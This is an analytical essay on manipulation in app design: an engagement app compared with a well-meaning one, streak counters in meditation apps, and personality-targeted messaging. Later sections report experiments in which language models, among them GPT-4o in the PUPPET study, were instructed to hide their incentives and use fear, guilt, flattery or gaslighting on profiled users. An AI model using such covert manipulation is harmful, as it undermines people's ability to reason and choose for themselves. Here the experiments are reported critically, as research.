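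The two apps get the same verdict under Gorin's definition because each algorithm keeps whatever raises its score, without checking whether it gives the user a good reason to do anything. The non-attachment system would show the photograph to a woman whose only winter coat has fallen apart if it lowered her reported craving. On a night when she has good reason not to shop, the photograph may happen to point her towards that reason, but the system would have shown it to her anyway. However, because the definition includes the word "deliberately", it may not apply to either app if the developers didn't realise that they had built a system that ignores reasons.

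Under Hanna's definition, one system can be manipulative when the other isn't, and it could be either one. The photograph might calm the shopper enough for her to ask whether she will ever wear a fourth black coat, but leave her upset and scrolling at one in the morning when the engagement system uses it. In that case, only the engagement system manipulates her. But the photograph might instead disgust her so much that she can't think sensibly about a coat she needs. Developers would have to find out how the photograph affects her thinking, and a weekly questionnaire about craving doesn't measure that.

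Renzo's definition suggests another reason the verdicts on the two systems might differ, which is that they use the same photograph to produce different behaviour. The photograph shows what can happen to clothes that people no longer want, so it has some bearing on whether to buy a coat. If the shopper sees it and decides not to buy one, she may be responding to a reason. If she sees it and scrolls for another half an hour, she isn't, because the photograph has no bearing on whether to keep scrolling.

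This is a problem for the argument about the two apps, though not for its first premise. A defender of the non-attachment system can accept that only the way an influence works matters, but deny that the photograph works the same way in both apps. The reply doesn't help with covert re-ranking. If the shopper buys less after either app moves a clip down her feed, it is because she saw less, not because the app gave her anything to consider.

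Under definitions based on hidden intentions, whether an app manipulates people depends on how open its company is. An engagement app could state on its first screen, "We want you to watch for as long as possible," while a non-attachment app could present itself as an ordinary news service. Only the non-attachment app would then count as manipulative, even though its aim is better.

What the shopper wants also matters under Whitfield's definition. If she has told the non-attachment app that she wants to stop buying clothes at night, its developers aren't trying to make her want something contrary to her will as they understand it. But when she wants the coat at midnight, whether the app manipulates her depends on whether her will is what she said when she signed up or what she wants now.

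### The publicity test

If an influence is suspect because it is hidden, designers could ask whether they would be able to defend it openly. Thaler and Sunstein adopt such a test from the philosopher John Rawls, under which a government should not choose a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its own citizens. Hansen and Jespersen quote two reasons that Thaler and Sunstein give: a government that violates the test faces embarrassment if the truth comes out, and it fails to respect its citizens because it treats them as tools. Thaler and Sunstein also recommend the test to private companies.

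The non-attachment system does better on this test. Its developers could announce, "We show you fewer new clothes because we want to help you stop craving them." The developers of the engagement system would find it harder to announce that they show people mouldy coats because shocked people keep scrolling. The good aim matters here because it gives the developers something to say in their defence.

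A technique can pass the test and still be manipulative, since the defence may be entirely about the goal. A health ministry might be willing to defend subliminal messages against smoking on the grounds that they save lives. Thaler and Sunstein tend to find subliminal advertising objectionable even when people have been told about it in advance, because nobody can see it or monitor it. The test also doesn't require anyone to tell users anything, only that the developers could defend what they do and would be willing to.

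Failing the test also doesn't prove that a technique is manipulative. A government might be unable to defend an accurate leaflet about contraception to a hostile public, but the leaflet would still be rational persuasion.

Hansen and Jespersen suggest asking about the user instead of the designer. They call a nudge transparent if the user could reasonably be expected to work out its purpose and method from encountering it. Disturbing pictures on cigarette packets are transparent. Their example of a non-transparent nudge is the stripes painted on Lake Shore Drive in Chicago, which make drivers feel they are speeding up as they approach a dangerous curve.

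Covert re-ranking fails this stricter test in both apps. A general notice that "we personalise your feed" wouldn't be enough, because the shopper still couldn't tell what the app had moved tonight or why. The photograph does better in the non-attachment system, at least if it appears when she opens a shopping page, because she can probably guess that it is meant to put her off buying. In the engagement system, she is unlikely to guess that it is meant to keep her scrolling.

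The philosopher Luc Bovens objects that nudges "work best in the dark". If so, developers who made them transparent would lose much of the benefit. Hansen and Jespersen reply with nudges that work in plain sight, such as painted footprints that lead to a rubbish bin. They conclude that a transparent nudge isn't manipulative in the sense that worries critics, which involves underhanded, deceptive or abusive tactics. That is plausible for the footprints, but an app that openly nags its users every evening would also be transparent, and many people would still call it manipulative.

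Openness can also help measure manipulation. In *Manipulation in Politics and Public Policy* (2024), Dowding and Oprea propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" for how manipulative an influence is and use further criteria to judge how wrong it is. On that approach, the developers' ability to defend their app in public wouldn't by itself settle both how manipulative the app is and how wrong it is.

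### The argument that framing is unavoidable

Developers might say they can't avoid influencing people, because a feed has to put something at the top and autoplay has to be on or off. Thaler and Sunstein make this argument about nudges in general. They compare designing a choice to designing a building, say no design is neutral, and conclude that opposition to nudging as such is a "literal non-starter".

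The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with an example. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. He notices a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse what Jones did. Similarly, the fact that people always face some non-rational influences doesn't by itself justify using such influences on them intentionally. Hansen and Jespersen make the point more bluntly by observing that everyone must die someday, but this doesn't justify killing anyone.

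The developers could reply that they must put the clips in some order, whereas Jones could have stood still. This is true, but it applies to very little of what they do. They could list clips by date or let the user choose the order. They don't have to find out which order affects each person most and then use it, or show anyone a photograph of mouldy coats. Autoplay is the best case for their argument because it needs a default setting, but even there the app could ask each user to choose when she installs it.

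Hansen and Jespersen acknowledge that knowing about these effects puts designers in a difficult position. A designer who knows that a barely noticeable feature affects people's health can ignore it, which seems careless, or use it for their benefit, which means influencing them in a way they can't see. People's freedom to choose otherwise doesn't resolve the difficulty. Hansen and Jespersen argue that nudges are meant for situations in which people often fail to act on their considered preferences, so the designer can't assume that people will manage to resist them.

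Jones's case may seem unfair to the non-attachment system because his aim is selfish. Suppose instead that a stranger has said where he needs to get off but is asleep on his feet when the car reaches that stop, and Jones bumps him out of the door to help him. Many people would forgive Jones because the stranger wanted to get off there, or because the bump did the stranger some good. Whether the car was crowded would make no difference.

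## Playing on weaknesses: streaks and notifications in meditation apps

Someone who sees "Day 47" on a meditation app's streak counter can easily guess that the counter is there to bring her back tomorrow. If it manipulates her, it more likely does so by playing on a weakness than by hiding its purpose.

### Rudinow's definition

*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) quotes a case that the philosopher Joel Rudinow described in 1978. A man called Smith wants to spend the night in a psychiatric clinic, but the admitting officer turns him away because the clinic is overburdened. Smith then climbs a water tower. The police talk him down, bring him back and suggest that the clinic keep him overnight, and this time the officer admits him. Smith manipulates the police by making them think he is a suicide risk, and the officer by leaving the clinic no real alternative.

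According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rudinow first defined manipulation as an attempt to influence someone through deception, through pressure, or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then dropped pressure from the list because he thought it was manipulative only when aimed at a supposed weakness that would leave the target unable to resist. The influencer only has to believe the weakness exists, so a salesman who flatters a customer because he thinks she is vain is trying to manipulate her even if she isn't.

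Rudinow's definition can cover the teenager who openly nags his parents and counts on them getting tired of it. But it needs an account of weakness, because a father's love for his daughter makes him easy to influence, and love isn't a weakness. On one workable account, people exploit a weakness when they rely on someone's tendency to respond more strongly than her reasons support. A school that phones the father to say his daughter is ill relies on his love, but gives him a good reason to come. A shop assistant who hints that buying her a cheaper bicycle would prove he doesn't care relies on guilt that the facts don't justify.

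### Shared weaknesses and weaknesses of the moment

Nearly everyone has some weaknesses of this kind. People tend to mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining the same thing, which psychologists call loss aversion. *The ABC of digital health* (2026) uses it to explain the streak in Headspace, where the count goes back to zero after a missed day, so giving up feels like a loss. Smashing Magazine's *Designing A Streak System* (2026), a guide for designers, lists progress, pride and fear of missing out as instincts that streaks can influence. Habit is another weakness, since someone who has opened an app after breakfast for months may open it without deciding to.

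Other weaknesses are specific to a person or a moment, such as loneliness after a divorce or tiredness at midnight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Michael Cholbi's suggestion that manipulation can work by wearing down people's resistance to temptation until they form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. It also notes that emotional desperation may make people especially vulnerable to pressure. This matters for meditation apps because many people turn to them when they are struggling. In *Developing and evaluating a Portuguese-language meditation App for medical students*, 25.2% of the students said they wanted to reduce their stress and anxiety.

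A user who has learned about loss aversion can allow for it whenever she sees a streak counter, but it is harder to guard against a message that arrives when she is least able to think about it. Both example apps send notifications at the hour when each user most often responds, and for some users that will be when they are tired or lonely. The algorithm can do this without detecting tiredness, because it only needs to record when people respond. If a woman usually taps at 11:40 p.m., the non-attachment system will send her a notification then that her 40-day streak is about to end.

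### Using a weakness for its owner's benefit

Suppose she has decided to meditate every evening but keeps putting it off. If she finally does it because she is afraid of losing her streak, one weakness has helped her overcome another.

There is a good case that nobody has exploited her. Exploiting someone usually means taking unfair advantage of her, and here she is the one who benefits. People do the same thing to themselves when they put the alarm clock across the bedroom. They also do it to each other, and the philosopher Patricia Greenspan observes that we more often endorse some manipulation in close relationships, as when someone cheers up a friend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two definitions that would support this view. On Anne Barnhill's definition, manipulation makes people fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that typically or probably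 aren't in their interest. On Robert Noggle's more recent account, manipulative pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement. A woman who thinks she should meditate, and does so because of the streak, is acting on her better judgement.

One argument that streaks are manipulative is that they rely on a disproportionate fear. Headspace itself says that people who lose their streak lose none of the benefits of meditation, so a user who dreads losing hers fears it more than the loss warrants. The same dread would bring her back to an app that did her no good. A streak reminder also differs from an alarm clock, because the sleeper puts the clock there herself, whereas a company chooses when to remind a user of her streak. Massimo Renzo argues that someone who manipulates a person into achieving her own goal still doesn't treat her as free to choose whether and how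 to pursue it.

The second argument is more convincing about the mechanism, and the first is more convincing about whether the user has been treated unfairly. If exploiting a weakness just means relying on it, both apps exploit one whenever they threaten a user with the loss of her streak. If it means taking unfair advantage, the benefit to her counts in the non-attachment system's favour. But that benefit can vary from night to night. If she thinks she should go to sleep but stays up to save her streak, the streak makes her act against her better judgement, whatever the app is for.

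### How the apps use streaks

Streak rules differ considerably between apps. Headspace's *How does the run streak feature work* explains that the count rises by one each time a user completes a meditation within 24 hours of the last one. Two sessions more than eight hours apart count as two days, but sleep music and bedtime audio don't count. After a little more than a day without a meditation, the count may return to zero. Users can hide the count in their profile or ask the company to correct a mistake.

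Insight Timer sends "Streak Saver" alerts to people who are about to lose a streak, though users can turn them off. According to Insight Timer's *How Do Milestones Work?*, the app also awards a milestone for meditating on seven consecutive days or 50 non-consecutive days. Users get a yellow star for their first milestone and a blue one for their hundredth, which would take 700 days if they earned every milestone with a seven-day streak.

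Some apps make it easy to repair a streak. Calm's *How to Restore a Broken Streak (Manual History)* tells users to pick the day they missed and enter a session by hand, and Balance's *How do I fix my streak* gives similar instructions. In Finch, a self-care app, users keep their streak just by opening the app each day. Finch's *Understanding Streaks* describes repairs in exchange for the app's "Rainbow Stones", as well as a pause mode for planned breaks. Ten Percent Happier's *Mindful Days Statistics in Your App Profile* describes a streak that counts weeks unless the user switches to days. Ten Percent Happier users can dismiss its statistics screens but can't disable them.

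Roots is an app for limiting screen time, and its *What are "Streaks"?* describes a streak that counts the days a user stays within her limits. One reward for a long streak is a "Pause", which gives her extra screen time on a particular day. Champion Health's *How does the Mindfulness Challenge work?* describes a workplace challenge with a team target for "mindful minutes" and a leaderboard on which employees stay anonymous unless they choose to share their results. Waking Up shows users how many sessions and minutes they have completed, and sends meditation reminders only to people who opt in, during hours they choose.

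A streak can put a lot of pressure on users or very little. A Calm user who misses Tuesday can restore her streak on Wednesday in a few taps, so she has little reason to fear losing it. Insight Timer alerts users to the loss just before it happens. Both features are called streaks, but this difference affects whether they play on loss aversion.

### Broken streaks, rewards and reminders

*On or Off Track* (Silverman and Barasch, 2022) reports seven experiments, with more than 4,000 participants, on how people respond when an app shows them an intact or a broken streak. Silverman and Barasch also describe the experiments in INSEAD Knowledge's *Consumer Streaks Are Motivating*. In one experiment, everyone did three strength exercises, which an app logged, and then a fourth. The researchers told some participants that the app hadn't logged the fourth, so their streak appeared broken. Of those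 with an intact streak, 66.23% chose another strength exercise over a different type, compared with 57.86% of those with a broken one.

All the participants knew they had done four exercises in a row, so the difference came from the record, not from what they had done. Silverman and Barasch conclude that people treat keeping a logged streak as a goal in itself. This supports the view that streaks can motivate people independently of their reasons for exercising or meditating. The effect was moderate, though, since most people whose log showed a broken streak also carried on.

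Broken streaks discouraged people more when they blamed themselves than when they blamed something outside their control, such as a fault in the app. A chance to repair the streak reduced the effect. In another experiment, participants used a language app to learn Portuguese or Hawaiian. Those with an intact streak in Portuguese were more likely to continue when the app highlighted it, and those with a broken streak were less likely to continue when the app highlighted the break. The same counter can therefore encourage a user during a streak and discourage her after she misses a day.

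*The Motivating Power of Streaks* reports that, across six experiments with 4,493 participants, payments that increased as people completed consecutive work tasks made them more persistent. But persisting while being paid is different from intrinsic motivation, doing something for its own sake. Psychologists have long worried that rewards can weaken intrinsic motivation, so that people do less once the rewards stop. To test this in a meditation app, researchers would have to remove the rewards and see who still meditates.

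The study of medical students suggests that developers have alternatives to warning people that they'll lose their streaks. After a week, 48.3% of the students who received no messages were still taking part, compared with 56.4% of those who received short scientific summaries and 67.8% of those who received motivating messages that explained the scientific findings in everyday language. The motivating messages combined encouragement with reasons to meditate, so the result doesn't show which of the two helped.

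More frequent prompts can drive people away. *Not Now, Ask Later* (2021) studied HabitLab, a tool that helps people spend less time online. HabitLab asked users how difficult they wanted its interventions to be, and many told the researchers they had uninstalled it because these questions annoyed them. In an experiment with 1,108 users over 528 days, people who got the question on 25% of visits kept the tool significantly longer than people who got it every time.

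### How quickly people leave

Most people soon stop using meditation apps, which gives developers an obvious reason to use streaks. *Real-World Meditation App Engagement*, a study of the app Medito, cites earlier estimates that about 42% of participants in meditation app trials drop out, compared with 13% to 20% for in-person mindfulness programmes. Outside trials, it reports that 90% of people stop using an app within a week. *Engagement With Meditation Apps* cites a figure of up to 94% within two weeks. A defender of streaks can argue that an app can't reduce people's cravings if they delete it after a few days.

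These figures don't show that people would do better if they stayed. *Engagement With Meditation Apps* notes that there is no clear guideline for how much meditation people need to benefit. Some people also leave because they have achieved what they wanted. *I'll Be Back* (2018) examined an activity-tracking app and found that significant progress towards a goal, such as losing weight or running faster, was associated with leaving. However, many of those users later came back with worse performance than when they left.

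It can be hard to tell whether a meditation app is succeeding or failing. In *App-based mindfulness meditation reduces stress in novice meditators*, a trial of Headspace, the benefits weakened by week 8. The researchers suggest that users may have felt so much better by week 5 that they meditated less or stopped. They couldn't check this because they had no continuous usage records and technical errors had made the participants' daily reports unusable.

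### Attachment to the count

A streak counter is a special problem in an app that teaches non-attachment, because it makes the user attached to her streak in order to teach her not to be attached. Meditation apps already have a milder version of this problem. In an essay about its own streak counter, Headspace says that some people have cried after accidentally missing a day, and others have been furious to find themselves back at zero even after skipping a day on purpose.

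The weekly questionnaire in the example would miss this. Suppose a user's craving to shop falls from 0.60 to 0.40, while her craving to keep her streak rises from zero to 0.30. If the questionnaire covers only shopping, snacking and scrolling, the system records an improvement of 0.20. If it also covered the streak, and the developers added the two figures, her total would have risen from 0.60 to 0.70. The new craving might still be the better one to have, since it takes up ten minutes a day and doesn't drain her savings. But she would have swapped one attachment for another, which isn't what the app is for.

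The Headspace essay's author, who trained as a monk, replies that monks also rely on structure. They commit to a certain number of years, keep a daily timetable and meditate for fixed periods. He says they used something like streaks all the time, as a tool and never for the sake of the number. He also describes a Headspace member who was approaching 1,500 consecutive days and worried that he was becoming fixated on the count. The man deliberately missed a day, went back to zero and meditated again the next day. The author doesn't recommend this, but he admires people who are free enough from the number to give it up.

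That story can support either side. The man learned to let go of his streak, a small exercise in non-attachment, but it took him about four years and he had to work against the counter to do it. The essay concludes that people's experience of the streak depends on their perspective, so anyone who finds it frightening should ignore it. This advice leaves the most anxious users to fix a problem that the company could reduce by letting the count fall slowly after a missed day instead of returning to zero.

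A stronger defence is that the streak is a temporary aid. The fear of losing it gets a beginner through the dull early weeks, and once she likes meditating or does it out of habit, she no longer needs the count. *The ABC of digital health* recommends that designers phase out external incentives as the behaviour becomes self-sustaining.

A long streak doesn't show that the user has reached that point. An article in Scientific American explains that habits are automatic, whereas streaks often take planning. Someone who runs a mile every calendar day may have to plan when to run if she crosses time zones. A meditator with a 200-day streak may likewise be organising her evenings to keep it going.

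*How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (2020) studied what happened when GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, removed the counters showing how many days in a row each person had contributed. The share of developers with streaks of more than 100 days fell permanently. Some people still pursued the 100-day goal without a counter, and many of them stopped almost exactly when they reached it. Programming isn't meditation, but the same method could test the defence.

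Researchers could randomly give new users of a meditation app a permanent streak counter, a counter that disappears after eight weeks, or no counter. They would follow everyone for a year, including people who deleted the app, and also ask about meditation done without the app.

| What the researchers measure | If the streak is a temporary aid | If the attachment lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Meditation after the counter disappears | Continues at a similar rate | Drops, perhaps after a round number of days |
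| Private records of the streak | Few people keep them | Many people keep them |
| Distress after a missed day | Fades over the months | Stays the same or grows |
| Craving in general, including for the streak | Stays low without the counter | Falls for shopping but not for the streak |

The group without a counter matters because people might have learned to meditate just as well without one. If so, the streak would be unnecessary even if everyone eventually dropped it. Users' own expectations about whether they will stop relying on the counter would be poor evidence, because *Not Now, Ask Later* found that people weakened their own programmes over time while expecting to strengthen them again soon.

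### Well-meaning apps that need subscribers

Even if a company could show that users outgrow the counter, it might have a financial reason to keep it. Insight Timer sells a renewing subscription, and Headspace offers a free trial followed by a paid plan. In an interview with the University of Colorado Boulder (2023), Barasch calls streaks a "win-win" because they help people do what they want to do while "that engagement means money for the business".

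She may be right about many users. A company that charges a flat fee doesn't earn more when a subscriber meditates for an hour instead of ten minutes, so it has less reason to keep subscribers online than a platform that sells advertisements. In INSEAD Knowledge, Silverman and Barasch advise companies to avoid alerts about broken streaks, let people repair them, and consider counting weeks instead of days. These changes would spare users some distress and also help companies keep customers.

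The two aims conflict when a user no longer needs the app. Her departure would be a success for the non-attachment system, but a subscription business would lose her next payment. A company could also make money by offering streak repairs, which relieve a worry that the company itself created. Almost half of the participants in Silverman and Barasch's research were willing to do something undesirable, such as watching an advertisement, to keep or repair a streak.

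A company's aim is difficult to infer from its app's features. Finch's rule that opening the app is enough may be kind to someone who can barely get out of bed, but it also rewards daily visits whether or not she does anything helpful. Records of how a company chooses between designs would be more informative. Suppose a version without streaks reduced craving just as much but led 5% fewer people to renew. Developers who kept the streak to avoid losing those renewals would be using subscribers' loss aversion to earn money, even if they also sincerely wanted subscribers to suffer less.

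## Matching messages to personality for good causes

Psychological targeting means fitting a message to a person's inferred traits, such as personality, to make it more effective. It relies on differences between people, unlike a streak counter, which relies on a dislike of loss that nearly everyone shares. Advertisers use it to sell things, but charities and savings services can use it too.

### How the matching works

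Suppose a savings app wants its users to put $100 aside. Its developers could proceed in four steps:

1. They estimate each user's traits. Researchers often use the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, which is a tendency to feel anxious and stressed. A user may answer a questionnaire, rating statements such as "I have frequent mood swings" from 1 to 5. Otherwise, software guesses her traits from digital traces, such as the pages she has liked or the text she reads.
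2. They write several versions of the message. One might present the $100 as a cushion for the user's family, and another as a way of getting ahead of her friends.
3. They send each user the version that suits her, so a very agreeable woman gets the one about her family.
4. They compare how much people save after a matched message, a generic one, and one written for a different kind of person.

The important comparison is between matched and generic messages. If matched messages beat only mismatched ones, the matching may have helped, or the mismatch may have put people off.

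Wrong guesses can also cancel the benefit. Suppose a matched message persuades 2 more people in every 100 than a generic one, and a mismatched message persuades 4 fewer. If the app guesses correctly for two thirds of its users, the gain is (2/3 × 2) − (1/3 × 4) = 0, so it persuades no more people than if it had sent everyone the generic message.

### From selling to saving

In 2017, the psychologist Sandra Matz and colleagues published three field experiments on Facebook that reached more than 3.5 million people. They used the pages people had liked to find audiences who were probably high or low in extraversion or openness, then showed them ads written for one type or the other. Matched ads brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases. Few people buy anything after seeing an ad, though, so an increase of 50% could mean 15 buyers in 100,000 instead of 10. Critics pointed out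 that Facebook's software decided who in each audience saw an ad, so the people who saw matched ads may have differed in other ways from those who saw mismatched ones.

Matz later applied the idea to saving. In a nationally representative sample of 2,447 people in the UK, she and her colleagues compared each person's savings goals with their Big Five scores. People whose goals fitted their personality reported higher savings, and this held in all 48 versions of the analysis. The survey can't show that the fit caused the saving, since people who have already saved a lot may find it easier to choose a goal they like. The researchers then ran a field experiment with several thousand low-income Americans, who were more likely to reach a savings target when the appeal matched their personality.

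That experiment is the best evidence that psychological targeting can serve a good cause. Its users had a goal most of them would endorse, and matching messages to their personality helped some of them reach it.

### Tailoring by language models

Language models can write a different message for each person at almost no cost. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) warn that this could produce a "manipulation machine" that targets people's individual vulnerabilities without any human input. They found that political ads tailored to personality were more effective than untailored ones. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) added pop-up warnings to such ads in three further studies, reported in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, but the tailored ads kept their advantage. Telling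 people about the targeting would therefore make an app more honest, but it wouldn't necessarily make the targeting less effective.

Other experiments found little or no gain from tailoring. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 information about each participant and had it write that person a political message on the spot. The messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones did no better overall than the untailored ones. Teeny and Matz cautioned against treating this as conclusive, and Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They had tailored messages to demographic attributes, with one model and one way of prompting it, and they expected that other methods might work better. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025)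 also found that customised messages weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

A frequently cited result seems to point the other way. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) mentions a study in which GPT-4, given demographic information about its opponents, was more persuasive than a human in roughly two thirds of trials. But that comparison with a human doesn't show how much the tailoring contributed, which would require comparing GPT-4 with and without the demographic information.

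Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did this on a much larger scale. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. In the simplest, the model received the participant's starting opinion and written explanation of it. The others used additional details, such as age and party affiliation, to train the model or to select its replies. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than 1 point.

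Instructions to give facts and evidence made a bigger difference. Models given these instructions moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Rational persuasion relies on facts, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A developer who avoids personal data and maximises persuasion with facts may therefore still mislead people.

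These experiments don't flatly contradict the ones that favour tailoring, because Simchon and colleagues matched messages to personality, whereas most of the studies that found little gain used demographics or political opinions. Pooling the research doesn't resolve the disagreement yet, since *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation.

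A person's state at a given moment may matter more than her profile. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), Wei, Qu and colleagues had 24 people argue with a chatbot while wearing a headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received these readings and instructions to adapt its tone to the person's state. In those conversations, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale than in the others. Opinions moved towards it in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings and 12 of 46 without them.

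Twenty-four people are too few to establish the size of such an effect, and the study varied the chatbot's instructions as well as its data. The result is still relevant to an app that sends notifications late at night, because data from a watch could show when a user is tense. The app could use that data to offer her a calming exercise or to time its notifications for when she is easiest to frighten.

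### Tailored appeals for charity

Few studies have tested tailoring for a good cause with real money. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, asked Americans to divide a 10-cent bonus between themselves and six cancer research charities. Each participant saw one social media post per charity. Some posts were generic, some suited the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and others suited someone quite different. A language model wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest.

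In the first experiment, with 658 participants, matched posts raised more than mismatched ones but no more than generic ones. In the second, with 642 participants, matched posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for mismatched ones. The gain over a generic post was about a quarter of a cent. Participants were dividing a fixed sum among charities on the same page, so part of the gain may have been money that would otherwise have gone to another charity.

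In both experiments, the language model's posts raised slightly more money than the human-written ones, and this advantage didn't depend on tailoring. Given these results, writing a better appeal for everyone would be at least as promising for a charity as collecting data on each donor's religion.

### The same tactics for harmful and prosocial ends

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) came closer to the paired example because they gave a chatbot the same tactics and varied its aim. They call their framework and dataset PUPPET. The 1,035 participants, from the US and the UK, each chose an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?" Before and after 5 to 10 exchanges with GPT-4o, they rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a related statement.

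The researchers assigned participants at random to six groups:

| | Personalised | Generic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful hidden incentive | Group 1 | Group 3 |
| Prosocial hidden incentive | Group 2 | Group 4 |
| Neutral assistant | Group 5 | Group 6 |

A harmful incentive might be to make a lonely person dependent on the chatbot, while the prosocial version might be to encourage healthy ways of coping. The chatbot's instructions in groups 1 and 2 differed only in the incentive, as did those in groups 3 and 4. In all four groups, the chatbot had to conceal its incentive. At each turn, it could use one of three tactics or none. The three came from a list that included fear, guilt, flattery and gaslighting. In the personalised groups, it also received a profile of the person that included their work, moral values, life goals and Big Five scores. It had to use this profile without ever mentioning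 it.

Across all groups, participants' beliefs changed by almost 16 points on average, in one direction or the other. When the chatbot had a harmful incentive, participants' odds of moving towards the belief favoured by that incentive were about twice as high.

The chatbot did use the profiles. In a small sample of conversations, human raters gave the personalised ones with a hidden incentive an average of 3.83 out of 5 for personalisation, against 2.00 for the generic ones. Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to read each conversation and predict the participant's final rating. Adding the participant's profile didn't consistently improve the predictions. This suggests that personality scores did little to help these models identify who would be easy to persuade, though it doesn't test whether tailoring persuades people.

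The doubled odds don't show that manipulative tactics work less well when the aim is good. A chatbot with a prosocial incentive was often steering people away from the harmful belief, so fewer of them would move towards it even if guilt and flattery worked equally well for both aims. The prosocial chatbot may also have had less room to change people's views. Many of the statements expressed the view that a chatbot with a harmful incentive would promote, such as "Companies generally act in users' best interests". Someone who already distrusts companies and rates that statement 20 out of 100 can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20, which leaves little room for a chatbot that encourages her to protect her data.

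A fairer comparison would use statements on which people start near 50 and arguments of similar strength on both sides. Even then, a smaller change in belief wouldn't make guilt or gaslighting harmless. A chatbot that tries to make a lonely man doubt his own perceptions treats him badly even if he doesn't change his mind, and even if the aim was to get him to phone a friend. Shen and colleagues also measured beliefs immediately after the conversation, so their measure leaves out later effects such as distrust or shame.

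They separately tested several automated tools for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Almost none of the tools' scores corresponded to how much people's beliefs had changed. Similarly, Google DeepMind found that a model's use of manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict its influence. So how much a message changes someone is a poor guide to how manipulative it is.

### Speaking to reasons or finding a lever

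Tailoring a message isn't suspect in itself. A doctor who wants two patients to walk more may talk to one about keeping up with his grandchildren and to the other about sleeping better. Each patient hears about a benefit that matters to him, and a standard leaflet might have mentioned neither. But the doctor might know that one patient panics easily, and dwell on the risk of amputation because that will get him out of the house. The doctor is then using what he knows to find out what will make the patient react, rather than which reasons apply to him.

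The same difference can arise in the non-attachment system. Suppose an anxious woman shops online at night to calm down. The app knows this because she has said so, and her questionnaire shows that she scores high on neuroticism. It could send her either of these messages:

- "You told us that shopping calms you, but that the worry is back by morning. Would you like to try a breathing exercise first?"
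- "Shopping again? Some people never get out of the debt that starts this way."

Both messages fit her personality, and both might stop her buying a coat. The first draws on her anxiety because anxiety is part of why she shops. If shopping doesn't relieve the worry for long, that counts against shopping by her own standards, and she can check the claim against her experience. The second relies on her tendency to feel more fear than the facts justify. Unless she is close to serious debt, the message would give anyone a poor reason to stop, and the app sends it to her because she is less able than most people to dismiss it.

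One way to tell the two messages apart is to ask what would change if she stopped being anxious. The first message would no longer apply to her, because she would have no worry to calm. The warning about debt would be just as relevant, but it would frighten her less.

Real messages often do both. A truthful reminder that her worry will return might help her during the day but frighten her late at night. If she has large debts, some fear is appropriate, and a frank warning would appeal to a reason she already has. Developers can't settle this from her personality score. They would need to know her finances, what she wants from shopping and how the message affects her thinking.

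The learning algorithm uses none of this and keeps whichever message most lowers reported craving among people like her. On Gorin's view, even the gentle message could therefore count as manipulation if the developers knowingly built the system to choose this way. It probably wouldn't count as manipulation on a view where only the message's effect on her matters.

The engagement system could likewise offer her a quiet film because films help her relax, or tell her that everyone else has already seen the video she is about to miss. The quiet film might appeal to a reason she has, even though the developers want her to keep watching. Knowing whether the aim is good or commercial therefore isn't enough to tell whether tailoring will address someone's reasons.

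The kind of information an app uses matters more. Developers could let it use what a user has said about her goals but not her neuroticism score or her pulse. This wouldn't exclude every frightening message, but it would make it harder for the app to single out people who frighten easily. The experiments suggest that messages might be only slightly less effective as a result, since tailoring often added little to a good generic message, though Matz's work on saving is a reason to expect some loss. But developers who want to justify using someone's anxiety for her own good would first have to show that a message that doesn't use it works less well.

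## Whether a good aim stops an influence from being manipulation

The argument about the two apps has two premises. The first is that whether an influence is manipulative depends only on how it works on the person, and the second is that the two apps work in the same way. Some definitions conflict with the first premise because they make manipulation also depend on what the person wants, what is good for her or what the influencer is trying to do. Some of these definitions also suggest a reply to the second premise.

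### The person's will and interests

In 1980, the political theorist Robert Goodin proposed a test that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. An influence is manipulative if it is deceptive and contrary to the person's "putative will", meaning what she presumably wants. One of his examples is when the American War Department was renamed the Department of Defense. People who adopt the new name also accept, usually without noticing, that someone is threatening the country.

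Suppose each app falsely tells the late-night shopper that most people her age have already finished tonight's session. If she has asked the non-attachment app to help her stop shopping, the lie serves her will, so it isn't manipulation by Goodin's test. If she enjoys shopping and downloaded the app only for its sleep music, the same lie is manipulation. The engagement app's lie is manipulation if she wants to go to bed, but not if she wants to spend the evening watching videos. The test therefore depends on what the user wants, which a commercial aim can match as well as a compassionate one.

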